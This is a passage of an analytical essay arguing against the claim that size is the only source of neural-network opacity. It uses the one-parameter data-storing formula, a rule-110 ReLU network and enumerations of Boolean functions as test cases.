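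It would be unfair to hold the small network to the centre's standard and large networks to a looser one. The centre does not think anyone is close to fully understanding its models, as it defines understanding, despite earlier work on modular addition. A fairer comparison uses the kind of evidence that Nanda and colleagues offered for their modular-addition network, which is about 500 times larger. They had close-fitting formulas for 433 of its 512 hidden units. The centre and its readers have formulas for six of the 432-parameter network's 16 units, so the smaller network is less well explained even by the looser standard.

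Effort may explain part of the difference, since several groups have worked on modular addition for years, but structure surely matters too. The modular-addition network repeats the same few waves across hundreds of units, so one formula covers many of them. In the small network, almost every unit has a different role.

### Does "unexplained so far" mean opaque?

As with modular addition, saying that the network outputs position 7 because the second-largest number is there does not explain this particular network. It also does not explain the network's errors on 4.7 per cent of lists. If no one can say more about the network than this, it is inference-opaque.

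We don't yet know whether anyone can say more than this. Under Humphreys's definition, the network may be opaque to today's researchers and transparent to later ones. Under Søgaard's, if someone explains it next year without any new kind of expertise, it was transparent all along, like the network for modular addition. The failure to explain it fully so far is evidence of opacity, but the evidence is weaker because progress hasn't stopped, and two readers working in their spare time added a good deal to what the centre had found.

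There are also general reasons to expect an explanation. In the essay *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director bets that every computational phenomenon has a good one. People who have closely studied a surprising result, such as billiard balls that collect on one side of a simulated table, have eventually understood it in essentially every case. The director makes a separate, riskier bet that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, and puts the chance of this at less than even. Both bets could be right without helping a human reader, if only a computer can use the explanations.

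Whether the network is opaque depends on what counts as a reasonable amount of time to understand it. If the limit is an afternoon for one expert, the network is opaque and the small-model hypothesis is false. If the limit is several years for a research community, nobody knows yet whether it is opaque. Søgaard cannot apply the short limit to large models and the long one to small models. Specialists have already spent far longer on the network's 432 parameters than most people would call reasonable.

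## A model with one parameter that fits any dataset

The recurrent network may be opaque with 432 parameters, but a model with only one parameter can reproduce any amount of data. Piantadosi (2018), in *One parameter is always enough*, built an equation with one adjustable number whose curve can pass as close as required to every point in a scatter plot. The demonstration was a plot in the shape of an elephant, described in Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018). Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used the same idea to produce small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". If any of these models is opaque, it seems to be the smallest possible counterexample to the small-model hypothesis.

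### How one number stores many

The trick is easiest to see in decimals. To store 0.27, 0.81 and 0.45, write their digits in a row as 0.278145. The first two digits give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.8145, which starts with the second value, and doing the same again leaves 0.45. Boué does this in binary, where each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and then hides the shifting inside a smooth formula:

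f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here α is the parameter, x is a value's position in the list (counting from zero), and τ is the number of binary digits kept for each value. Taking arcsin √α turns α into an angle. Each step along the list multiplies this angle by 2^τ, which shifts its binary digits. Whole turns don't change the sine, so they drop out, as whole numbers do in the decimal version.

With τ = 8, each step multiplies the angle by 256. The values 0.5, 1 and 0.25 can be stored by hand as follows:

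1. Find the angle whose squared sine equals each value. These are 45°, 90° and 30°.
2. Divide the second angle by 256 and the third by 256², and add all three: 45° + 0.3515625° + 0.0004578° = 45.3520203°.
3. Take the squared sine of the total, which gives α = 0.506143758.

The formula then recovers the list.

| Position x | Angle | Angle without whole turns | Output | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
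| 0 | 45.352° | 45.352° | 0.506 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 11,610.117° | 90.117° | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,972,190° | 30° | 0.250 | 0.25 |

Most angles need rounding to eight binary digits of a full turn before this works. Boué proves that the error is always less than π/2^(τ−1), which is about 0.025 for τ = 8. A larger τ makes the error as small as desired.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

Storing 1,000 values at eight bits each takes about 8,000 bits, so α needs some 2,400 decimal digits. One of the colour pictures has 3,072 values and takes about 24,600 bits. Computers ordinarily store numbers in 32 or 64 bits, so Boué has to use special software for the arithmetic.

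The parameter count is one for every dataset. Piantadosi concludes that counting parameters fails as a measure of a model's complexity, and Boué suggests measures such as description length, which is measured in bits. The formula adds a small fixed amount to this length, and α adds an amount that grows with the data. An α that stores 1,000 values takes as many bits as 250 ordinary parameters at 32 bits each, about the size of a conventional spam filter. An α that stores a million values takes as many bits as 250,000 parameters, which is large by Søgaard's standard.

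If size is measured by description length, a one-parameter model that encodes a whole library no longer counts as small, but size alone is still not enough to make a model opaque. The majority classifier with 500,001 features takes about 32 million bits to write out in full, yet one sentence explains it. A defender of the claim that size is enough could count only the bits in the shortest possible description, which would make that classifier small, along with any model that is large only because of redundant padding. But the claim would then be close to true by definition on the stricter reading of "in general", because nobody can give a short and exact account of a model's behaviour across all inputs if its shortest exact description runs to millions of bits.

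### Whether the model is learned, and whether it is opaque

Boué writes that α is not really learned, because it is just the training data in another form. In one example, α has about 230 decimal digits and stores 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index. The formula reproduces those 95 values, but its later outputs jump randomly within the range of the earlier prices, because the digits that follow have nothing to do with the index.

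The model is learned in the broad sense that Boué's encoding procedure sets α from examples, and a lookup table can be learned the same way. But people usually expect a learned model to give sensible outputs for inputs it has not seen, and this one cannot. The usual way of training networks could not find α, because it relies on small changes to a parameter having manageable effects, and the output for the thousandth value can change more than 2^7,992 times as fast as α does.

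Even if the model counts as learned, it is not a convincing case of opacity. An expert who knows the encoding can say that the output at position 2 is 0.25 because the third block of digits in the angle stands for 30°. They can also say that changing that block would change the third output, barely affect the first two and have no effect on any later ones. As with the lookup table, each output is easy to explain, but unless the data follow a pattern, no explanation of all the outputs is shorter than the data.

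Someone who saw only the formula and 2,400 digits might be baffled. In the plain binary version, the digits contain the data in order. In the sine version, the reader must first turn α back into an angle to see the data, an addition Boué calls "makeup". Both versions have one parameter and store the same data, so the extra difficulty comes from not knowing how the data were encoded. Søgaard's definition is about experts, and an expert on chaotic systems would probably recognize the formula, since Piantadosi built the original from results already known in that field.

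### Søgaard's footnote on unequal parameters

Søgaard grants in a footnote that some parameters play more complex roles than others, and gives two examples. The first is that some problems need 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters in a network with a single hidden layer (524,289 for N = 20) but only a number proportional to N in a deeper one. The second is a product of shifted sine waves, which is arguably harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers. But Søgaard maintains that only the number of waves, or of whole numbers, is enough to cause opacity.

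This does not account for the one-parameter model, because Boué's formula contains one sine wave whether it stores three values or three million. If the larger version is opaque and the smaller one is not, the number of waves cannot be the reason. Søgaard could reasonably reply that a number with 24 million binary digits is not really one parameter, but that measures size in bits instead of parameters. The better defence of the small-model hypothesis is that someone who knows the code can explain every output.

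According to the footnote, depth makes a network more complex because its parameters interact more. A model can also increase these interactions without adding parameters, by using the same few repeatedly.

### Short rules that run for a long time

Boué's formula gives in one step the result of many rounds of a process of this kind, the logistic map. Each round replaces a number z with 4z(1 − z). If z is the squared sine of an angle, the new number is the squared sine of twice that angle. Starting from α = 0.506143758, eight rounds therefore give the second stored value, and sixteen give the third. In a list of 1,000 values, the last one appears after 7,992 rounds.

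Each round uses up one binary digit of the starting number, so the result soon depends on digits that nobody would normally record. According to MathWorld's *Logistic Map*, John von Neumann suggested the map as a random number generator in the late 1940s. Yet someone who knows the starting number precisely enough can use the sine formula to calculate the result of a later round directly.

Chaos theory had shown that predicting a system may require knowing its exact starting state as well as its rules. Wolfram goes further in *A New Kind of Science*, arguing that for some systems, even someone who knows both can find the outcome only by doing nearly as much work as the system itself. He calls these systems "computationally irreducible". He adds that a formula for the outcome helps only if it is easy to evaluate, because one can always construct some formula in principle.

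Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 256 possible rules. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three cells are 1. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that, to their knowledge, it is the only one of the 256 that anyone has proved irreducible.

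*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a related idea in philosophy. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting state but can be derived only by simulation. For example, the R pentomino is a pattern of five live cells in Conway's game of life that throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

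### A network with sixteen parameters

A small neural network can inherit this difficulty. If *l*, *c* and *r* are the values of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, three ReLU units are enough to compute rule 110:

new value = ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c + r − 1) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2)

For the cells 0, 1, 1 this gives 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and for 1, 1, 1 it gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The network has sixteen weights and constants, including those that are zero. Its whole training set would be the eight combinations of values for three cells. A training algorithm could in principle find these weights.

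Suppose the network updates every cell in a long row 1,000 times, and the output is the final value of one cell. That value can depend on a million updates, and a person checking one per second would need about 35 eight-hour days to check them all. Some inputs are easy. For example, a row of zeros stays all zeros. But if the starting row encodes a long computation, running the network may be the fastest way to find the answer.

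The number of steps matters as much as the rule. The recurrent network with 432 parameters runs for only ten steps, so anyone with a computer can get its output at once. It is hard to understand because its hidden units haven't been deciphered, whereas what every weight does in the network for rule 110 is obvious.

### Foreseeing an output and explaining it

People can be unable to predict what a model will do but able to explain why it did it, and the reverse is also possible. The ensemble built on the subset-sum problem has a rule that fully explains its outputs, even if nobody can tell whether it ever outputs 0. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* describes a variant of the game of life in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few shapes that stay still or blink.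 Bedau knows this from watching many runs, much as people know that a rock can break a window. Someone can therefore predict roughly how a run will end without being able to derive it from the rule.

The network for rule 110 falls between these cases. An expert can state the rule in one sentence, and it correctly explains every update. But the expert may be able to explain why a cell is 1 after 1,000 steps only by listing the updates that led there. Bedau notes that such derivations can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey or understand. The expert also couldn't say what would have happened if one cell in the starting row had been different without running the network again. Beisbart's Susan had the same trouble with a simulation, even though she had checked every step.

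Whether this makes the network opaque depends again on how one reads "in general", but the two readings give the reverse of the answers they gave for a patternless lookup table. The table is easy to explain for any input one picks but hard to explain as a whole. Anyone can learn the network's general rule in a minute, though a single output may have no short explanation. Someone who wants a reason for the output on whatever input one picks could therefore call the network a small opaque model, with 16 parameters and a description of a few dozen bits.

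Søgaard would probably attribute this network's opacity to the length of its computation, since Søgaard's account of why networks are opaque says that "the number of computations is much more than we can grasp." In a model that uses each parameter about once per input, the number of computations rises with the number of parameters. This network has only one parameter but performs many computations, so the remark supports running time, not parameter count, as a source of opacity.

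If there is no shortcut around the simulation, better mathematics will not help. Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on human limits, since a calculator far faster than any person would still have to go through the simulation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that weak emergence can only be about what people can know.

Even so, a short explanation may answer a less detailed question. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that describe groups of cells instead of single ones. For rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, they divided the cells into groups of three and counted a group as "on" only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 then match one step of a much simpler rule, under which a group stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. Large blocks of 1s therefore shrink from the edges until they vanish, and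 an expert can explain why without following any single cell.

They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules, but these descriptions can leave out almost everything of interest. One description of rule 110 tracks only a five-cell pattern that can appear only in the starting row. They found none for the other 16 rules, and they do not know whether they lacked computing power or there is a deeper reason.

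## What a proof that size is the only source would have to show

According to Søgaard, proving that size is the only source of opacity would require going through every possible source and showing that only size is sufficient. The article examines five sources, but nobody has a complete list. Israeli and Goldenfeld had a complete list to work through, because there are exactly 256 rules of the kind they studied.

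### How the three claims depend on one another

Let s(m) be the size of a model m. The claims about size can then be written as follows:

- Sufficiency claim: there is a size N such that every model with s(m) > N is opaque.
- Only-source claim: for every property other than size, at least one transparent model has that property.
- Small-model hypothesis: every model with s(m) ≤ k is transparent, where k is a bound that someone chose in advance.

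If the small-model hypothesis is true, then a small nonlinear model is transparent, so nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque. The same reasoning applies to any other property that some small model has, including properties nobody has thought of yet. Proving the hypothesis would therefore be a better plan than ruling out a list of properties one by one.

The plan leaves out properties that no small model can have. Some of these, such as having a million hidden units, are just ways of describing size, but others are distinct from it. For example, writing fluent English on any subject probably takes a great many parameters, so studying small models cannot show whether that ability is itself a source of opacity. Ruling it out would require a large, fluent model that is also transparent, which nobody has.

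The claim that size is the only source of opacity does not imply the small-model hypothesis, because every model with both properties A and B might be opaque even if neither property is enough alone. Similarly, two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

This conclusion depends on what counts as one property. If "having both A and B" counts, it is a sufficient source other than size, and the only-source claim is false. If anything counts, a single small opaque model refutes the claim, because "being identical to this model" is a property that only an opaque model has. "Being opaque" would also count, and it is sufficient for opacity by definition. The only-source claim therefore needs a rule about which properties to consider, and Søgaard does not give one. A reasonable rule would admit only properties that many different models can share and that people can recognize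 without knowing whether anyone understands the model.

The sufficiency claim is independent of the other two. If size means the number of parameters, the majority classifier is a counterexample for every N, because one sentence can explain it no matter how many features it has. The only-source claim could still be true, but it would mean something different. If neither size nor anything else on the list is enough by itself, opacity always comes from a combination.

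### Combinations of the five properties

Søgaard considers the objection that neural networks are opaque because they are large, continuous, nonlinear, instrumental and incremental all at once. Søgaard first replies that many networks lack one of these properties. Some have no nonlinear functions between their layers, and others use binary parameters. If these networks are opaque, opacity does not require all five properties. But this does not address the objection that several properties together might be enough.

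Networks without nonlinear functions are also a doubtful example of opacity. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, and an expert can merge any number of linear layers into one linear model in the same way.

The first part of the reply also includes an argument, based on online random forests, that instrumentality and incrementality together are not enough to make a model opaque. Even if Mondrian forests had both properties, this would settle only one of the eleven combinations of the four properties other than size (six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together).

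The second part of the reply is that Søgaard found no small opaque model in the literature. This is some evidence against all eleven combinations, but a failed search cannot rule any of them out.

A surer way to rule out all eleven combinations is to find one transparent model with all four properties, because if any combination were sufficient, every such model would be opaque. The ten-parameter recurrent network that finds the smaller of two numbers is such a model. It computes with continuous values, uses ReLU and relies on two hidden units that nobody gave a meaning. Whether it learned from small batches does not matter, because an identical network that did would be just as easy to explain. Søgaard is therefore right that the other four properties are not enough, even together.

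The same shortcut would work for a longer list. Twenty properties form more than a million combinations, and a single transparent model with all twenty would rule out all of them. However, the model would need a high enough degree of each property. Two hidden units without a given meaning are a mild case of instrumentality. The network with 432 parameters has sixteen, and the specialists who studied it could not interpret most of them. The smaller network shows that a model can rely on two such units and still be transparent, but not that it could rely on sixteen.

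### Why the list has no natural end

Researchers keep adding to the list of sources of opacity. Stein and Raidl point out that Søgaard does not discuss how complexity, in the sense used in the natural sciences, contributes to training-opacity. They take their own sources of learning opacity from research on complex systems, but acknowledge that scientists in that field still disagree about which qualities make a system complex and how to measure them. A list taken from that research would therefore not be final either.

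Dividing the existing sources more finely also makes the list longer. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* separates opacity in the training data from opacity in the training procedure and in the finished model. It also adopts a five-level description of computational systems, from the functions they compute down to their physical operation on hardware. A system can be opaque at any level that a particular person needs to understand.

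Facchini and Termine also reject the common view that opacity is an intrinsic property of a system. In their example, scientists who study human vision find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built like a brain could perform visual tasks. If opacity varies this much with people's purposes, no property of a model can be enough to make it opaque. Søgaard's definition avoids the problem by holding both the reader and the question fixed.

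Mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases, so an endless list of possible sources does not make a proof impossible. But they need a definition that covers every case. A proof about all even numbers, for example, can use the fact that each one is twice a whole number. Nobody has a comparable definition of a possible source of opacity.

### Candidates missing from the five

Some of the sources that other writers propose could count against the only-source claim. Søgaard's definition excludes others from the start.

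| Candidate | Can it cause inference-opacity, as Søgaard defines it? | Small transparent model that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense interaction | Yes | Recurrent network with ten parameters |
| Long running time | Yes | Network that tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s |
| Hidden variables without a human concept | Yes | Tree that tests twice one input minus another |
| Inputs without a human concept | Probably not | Not needed if excluded |
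| Secrecy | No, because the expert can inspect the model | Not needed |
| Lack of training in the reader | No, because the reader is an expert | Not needed |
| Confusing code or faulty hardware | No, because the definition is about the algorithm | Not needed |

Dense interaction between a network's parts is the most obvious omission. Søgaard grants that the dependencies in dense networks add to their complexity but treats the resulting opacity as a matter of size. Facchini and Termine say complexity depends on both a system's size and its "format", meaning the types of parts it has and how they are related. This fits OpenAI's finding that a sparser network can be easier to explain without having fewer weights. But dense interaction alone does not make a network opaque. In the ten-parameter network, each of the two hidden units affects itself and the other, yet researchers understand the network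 almost completely.

A computation's running time is a separate issue from its speed. Humphreys described some computations as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow as it happens, yet people can examine it afterwards. A very long computation is a more serious problem, because nobody has time to examine all of it.

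Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's program for proving the four-colour theorem, for example, took more than a month to check 1,834 graphs. Beisbart cites the proof as something no human could check in a reasonable time. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* nevertheless classes the program as transparent, because Appel and Haken knew exactly what procedure it followed and could in principle say which graph it was checking at any moment. Both descriptions are correct, because an expert can say why the program accepts a graph without being able to repeat its work.

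Appel and Haken's program was not a learned model, but a small network can make the same point. Suppose its state *s* starts at 0, and for each digit *x* (0 or 1) it computes

new state = s + x − 2 × ReLU(s + x − 1).

The state switches between 0 and 1 whenever the network reads a 1. After a million digits, it is 1 if the number of 1s was odd and 0 if it was even. A long running time is therefore not enough to make a network opaque. If the network for rule 110 is opaque, it must be because it runs for a long time and there is no shortcut.

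### Missing concepts

A model may also be hard to explain because it relies on patterns people have no concept for. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder summarize as how a network learns and what it learns. According to Søgaard, Boge considers opacity about what was learned, or "what-opacity", unique to deep networks. Søgaard replies that what-opacity must then differ from inference-opacity, because people also attribute inference-opacity to other kinds of model, such as stacked ensembles. Søgaard does not explore the difference.

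Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares deep networks with two kinds of scientific model. In an ordinary linear regression, nearly every variable stands for something in the world. In a lattice gas model, which simulates a fluid with points on a grid, most parts do not correspond to parts of a real fluid, but the model can still reproduce large-scale patterns of flow. Duede argues that deep networks are more like the lattice gas, because researchers have no good general reason to think that individual units stand for particular aspects of what the network models.

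An expert can describe a small model's hidden variable in terms of the inputs even if it matches no concept, so such a variable does not make the model opaque. But sometimes the inputs mean nothing to people either. Facchini and Termine note that developers often convert raw data into a form that people cannot interpret, and that they usually cannot reverse the conversion. Suppose a decision tree has one split and outputs 1 if feature 17 of a converted medical scan is above 0.3. An expert can say which number led to the output, but not what that number has to do with the patient.

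This tree would be the simplest possible counterexample to the small-model hypothesis if an explanation had to use concepts that people understand. Søgaard's definition probably rules out this counterexample, because it concerns why the model gives *y* for *x*, and *x* is whatever the model receives. Søgaard also sets aside what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls external opacity, which concerns how a model represents its data.

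The exclusion also matters for ordinary trees. Facchini and Termine describe a molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations cause a disease. The biologist would consider a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, because neither reveals the mechanism.

### Secrecy, skill and levels of transparency

Two of the three sources of opacity in Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* are secrecy and lack of technical knowledge. Søgaard's definition excludes both by requiring an expert who can inspect the model. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity from the "standard" opacity of machine learning, which affects experts as well as users.

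These exclusions are reasonable, but they make the claim that size is the only source of opacity true partly by definition. A model kept secret is opaque to outsiders in the everyday sense, whatever its size. Even the kind of opacity that remains on Burrell's list does not come from size alone. Creel quotes Burrell as saying that it comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimization in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

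Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when a particular computer ran the program on particular data. Both of Søgaard's kinds of opacity are functional. So a small tree written in deliberately scrambled code is not a counterexample to the claim that size is the only source, and neither is one that gives strange outputs because of a faulty chip.

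Two of Creel's examples at the functional level could still add to the list. One is the kludge, a repair that has no principled reason behind it but makes a program work. Climate models accumulate kludges as scientists join separate models of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, which can make it hard to tell what algorithm the whole program follows.

The other example is genetic programming, which builds programs from random fragments, tests them on a task, and repeatedly mixes and alters the best ones. Creel describes the results as often complex, long and unintuitive. A program can be unintuitive without being long, so short evolved programs would be a good place to look for small opaque models.

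### When everything counts as size

Søgaard can answer many of these candidates the same way as the objection about long sequences of ReLUs, by saying that they are forms of size. Søgaard calls a high number of inputs "a reference to size". But if depth, the number of inputs and running time all count as size, any model that is hard to understand for one of these reasons counts as large. Someone could similarly defend the claim that only thick books are hard to read by calling a difficult ten-page poem thick with meaning.

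Neither running time nor description length, used consistently, protects both the sufficiency claim and the small-model hypothesis. The majority classifier with 500,001 features is transparent but large by running time, because it adds up half a million contributions, so it counts against the sufficiency claim. The network for rule 110 is small by description length and may be opaque, which would count against the small-model hypothesis. A defender can avoid both problems by switching measures, calling the classifier small because its rule takes one sentence and the network large because it performs up to a million updates.

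A small model could be defined as one that stays below separate limits on its parameters, inputs, steps and bits. This definition would not be circular as long as someone set the limits before examining any models, and it would make the small-model hypothesis more plausible. But "size is the only source" would then mean that opacity can come from any of four different properties, which is close to what Søgaard's critics believe.

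The choice also has practical consequences. Søgaard concludes from the thesis that research on transparency should focus on summarizing networks as models with fewer parameters. If running time or dense interaction is what makes networks opaque, a model with fewer parameters could be as hard to understand, or harder.

### A proof that does not need the list

Researchers could avoid the list by trying to prove the small-model hypothesis directly. They would first have to settle four things:

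1. how to measure size, and the bound below which a model counts as small;
2. who the reader is, and what tools they may use;
3. how much time the reader has;
4. what counts as an explanation.

They would then have to prove that for every model below the bound, the reader can find an explanation within the time limit. It would be easier to prove that an explanation exists which the reader could follow if someone else provided it, but Søgaard's definition requires experts to give the explanation after inspecting the model. Finding an explanation can be much harder than learning it. For modular addition, people can learn in an hour what took researchers a great deal of work to discover.

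How size is measured affects what kind of proof is possible. If size is the number of parameters, and a parameter can be any real number, there are infinitely many models with just one parameter. If size is measured in bits, the number of models below any bound is finite, and researchers could in principle check them all. With a bound of 20 bits, there are about two million models. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up 13,824 bits, so the number of ways to set them has 4,162 digits.

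### All the functions of two yes/no inputs

The proof is easy to complete for a very small model. Suppose the model takes two yes/no inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 or 0. There are four possible input combinations, and each can lead to either output, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Let an explanation be a phrase that specifies exactly when the output is 1.

| Inputs that give 1 | Number of functions | When the output is 1 |
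|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Never |
| One | 4 | Both are yes; neither is yes; only *a* is yes; only *b* is yes |
| Two | 6 | *a* is yes; *a* is no; *b* is yes; *b* is no; exactly one is yes; both are the same |
| Three | 4 | At least one is yes; at least one is no; unless only *a* is yes; unless only *b* is yes |
| All four | 1 | Always |

Each function has an explanation of no more than five words, and an expert can find it by trying the four inputs. The tree for coloured shapes computes one of these sixteen functions. If *a* means "red" and *b* means "cylinder", the tree outputs 1 when *a* and *b* have the same value.

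This proves the small-model hypothesis for models with two yes/no inputs, but only if a rule connecting inputs to outputs counts as an explanation. A billion-parameter network with two such inputs also computes one of these sixteen functions, so it is transparent by this standard too, and the number of parameters makes no difference. If an explanation must also cover how this network produces its outputs, as it did for modular addition, listing the functions is not enough, and the proof would have to cover every model that computes each one.

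The number of functions also grows extremely fast. With *n* yes/no inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations of input values and 2^(2ⁿ) yes/no functions, so adding one input squares the number of functions.

| Yes/no inputs | Possible inputs | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | A number with 315,653 digits |

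At one function a minute for eight hours a day, explaining every function of four inputs would take about 137 days, and explaining every function of five inputs would take about 24,500 years. Many of these functions are nearly the same, however, because renaming the inputs, or swapping "yes" and "no" for an input or the output, hardly changes how difficult a function is to explain. Grouping functions that differ only in these ways reduces the sixteen functions of two inputs to four kinds, the functions of four inputs to 222 kinds and the functions of five inputs to 616,126. A small team could explain all the five-input kinds in a year or so. With six inputs there are about 200 trillion kinds, too many to go through one at a time.

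The 256 functions of three inputs are the cellular automaton rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied. If a model applies one of these rules once, an expert can explain it with a table of eight rows. Rule 110 becomes difficult to explain only when a model applies it many times, so a bounded proof would need to limit the number of steps as well as the model's size.

### What the proof would have to count as an explanation

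With twenty inputs, almost no function has a short explanation. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2^24,000 different pages, enough to explain only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 functions. Most of these functions have no pattern, like the lookup table with a million random entries.

But a small model cannot compute most of them. Only 2^1,000 models can be written in exactly 1,000 bits, so together they compute at most 2^1,000 functions. Each of those functions has an exact 1,000-bit description, which is the model itself. If copying out the model counted as explaining it, the small-model hypothesis would be trivially true for any size bound low enough that an expert had time to copy the model.

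This standard is too weak, because Beisbart's super-scientist Susan knows every step of a simulation and still may not understand it. A better standard might require the expert to predict, without rerunning the model, how changing an input would change the output. But the expert would probably fail this test on the network for rule 110 after many steps, even though the network takes only a few dozen bits to describe. A proof that size is the only source would therefore need to limit the number of steps or treat the rule itself as the explanation.

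Mathematics could supply only part of the proof. Mathematicians might show that every model below a certain size and running time can be explained accurately in at most twenty rules, and that a given procedure always finds such an explanation. But only experiments with people can settle whether an expert can carry out that procedure in an afternoon and then use the rules to predict what the model will do.
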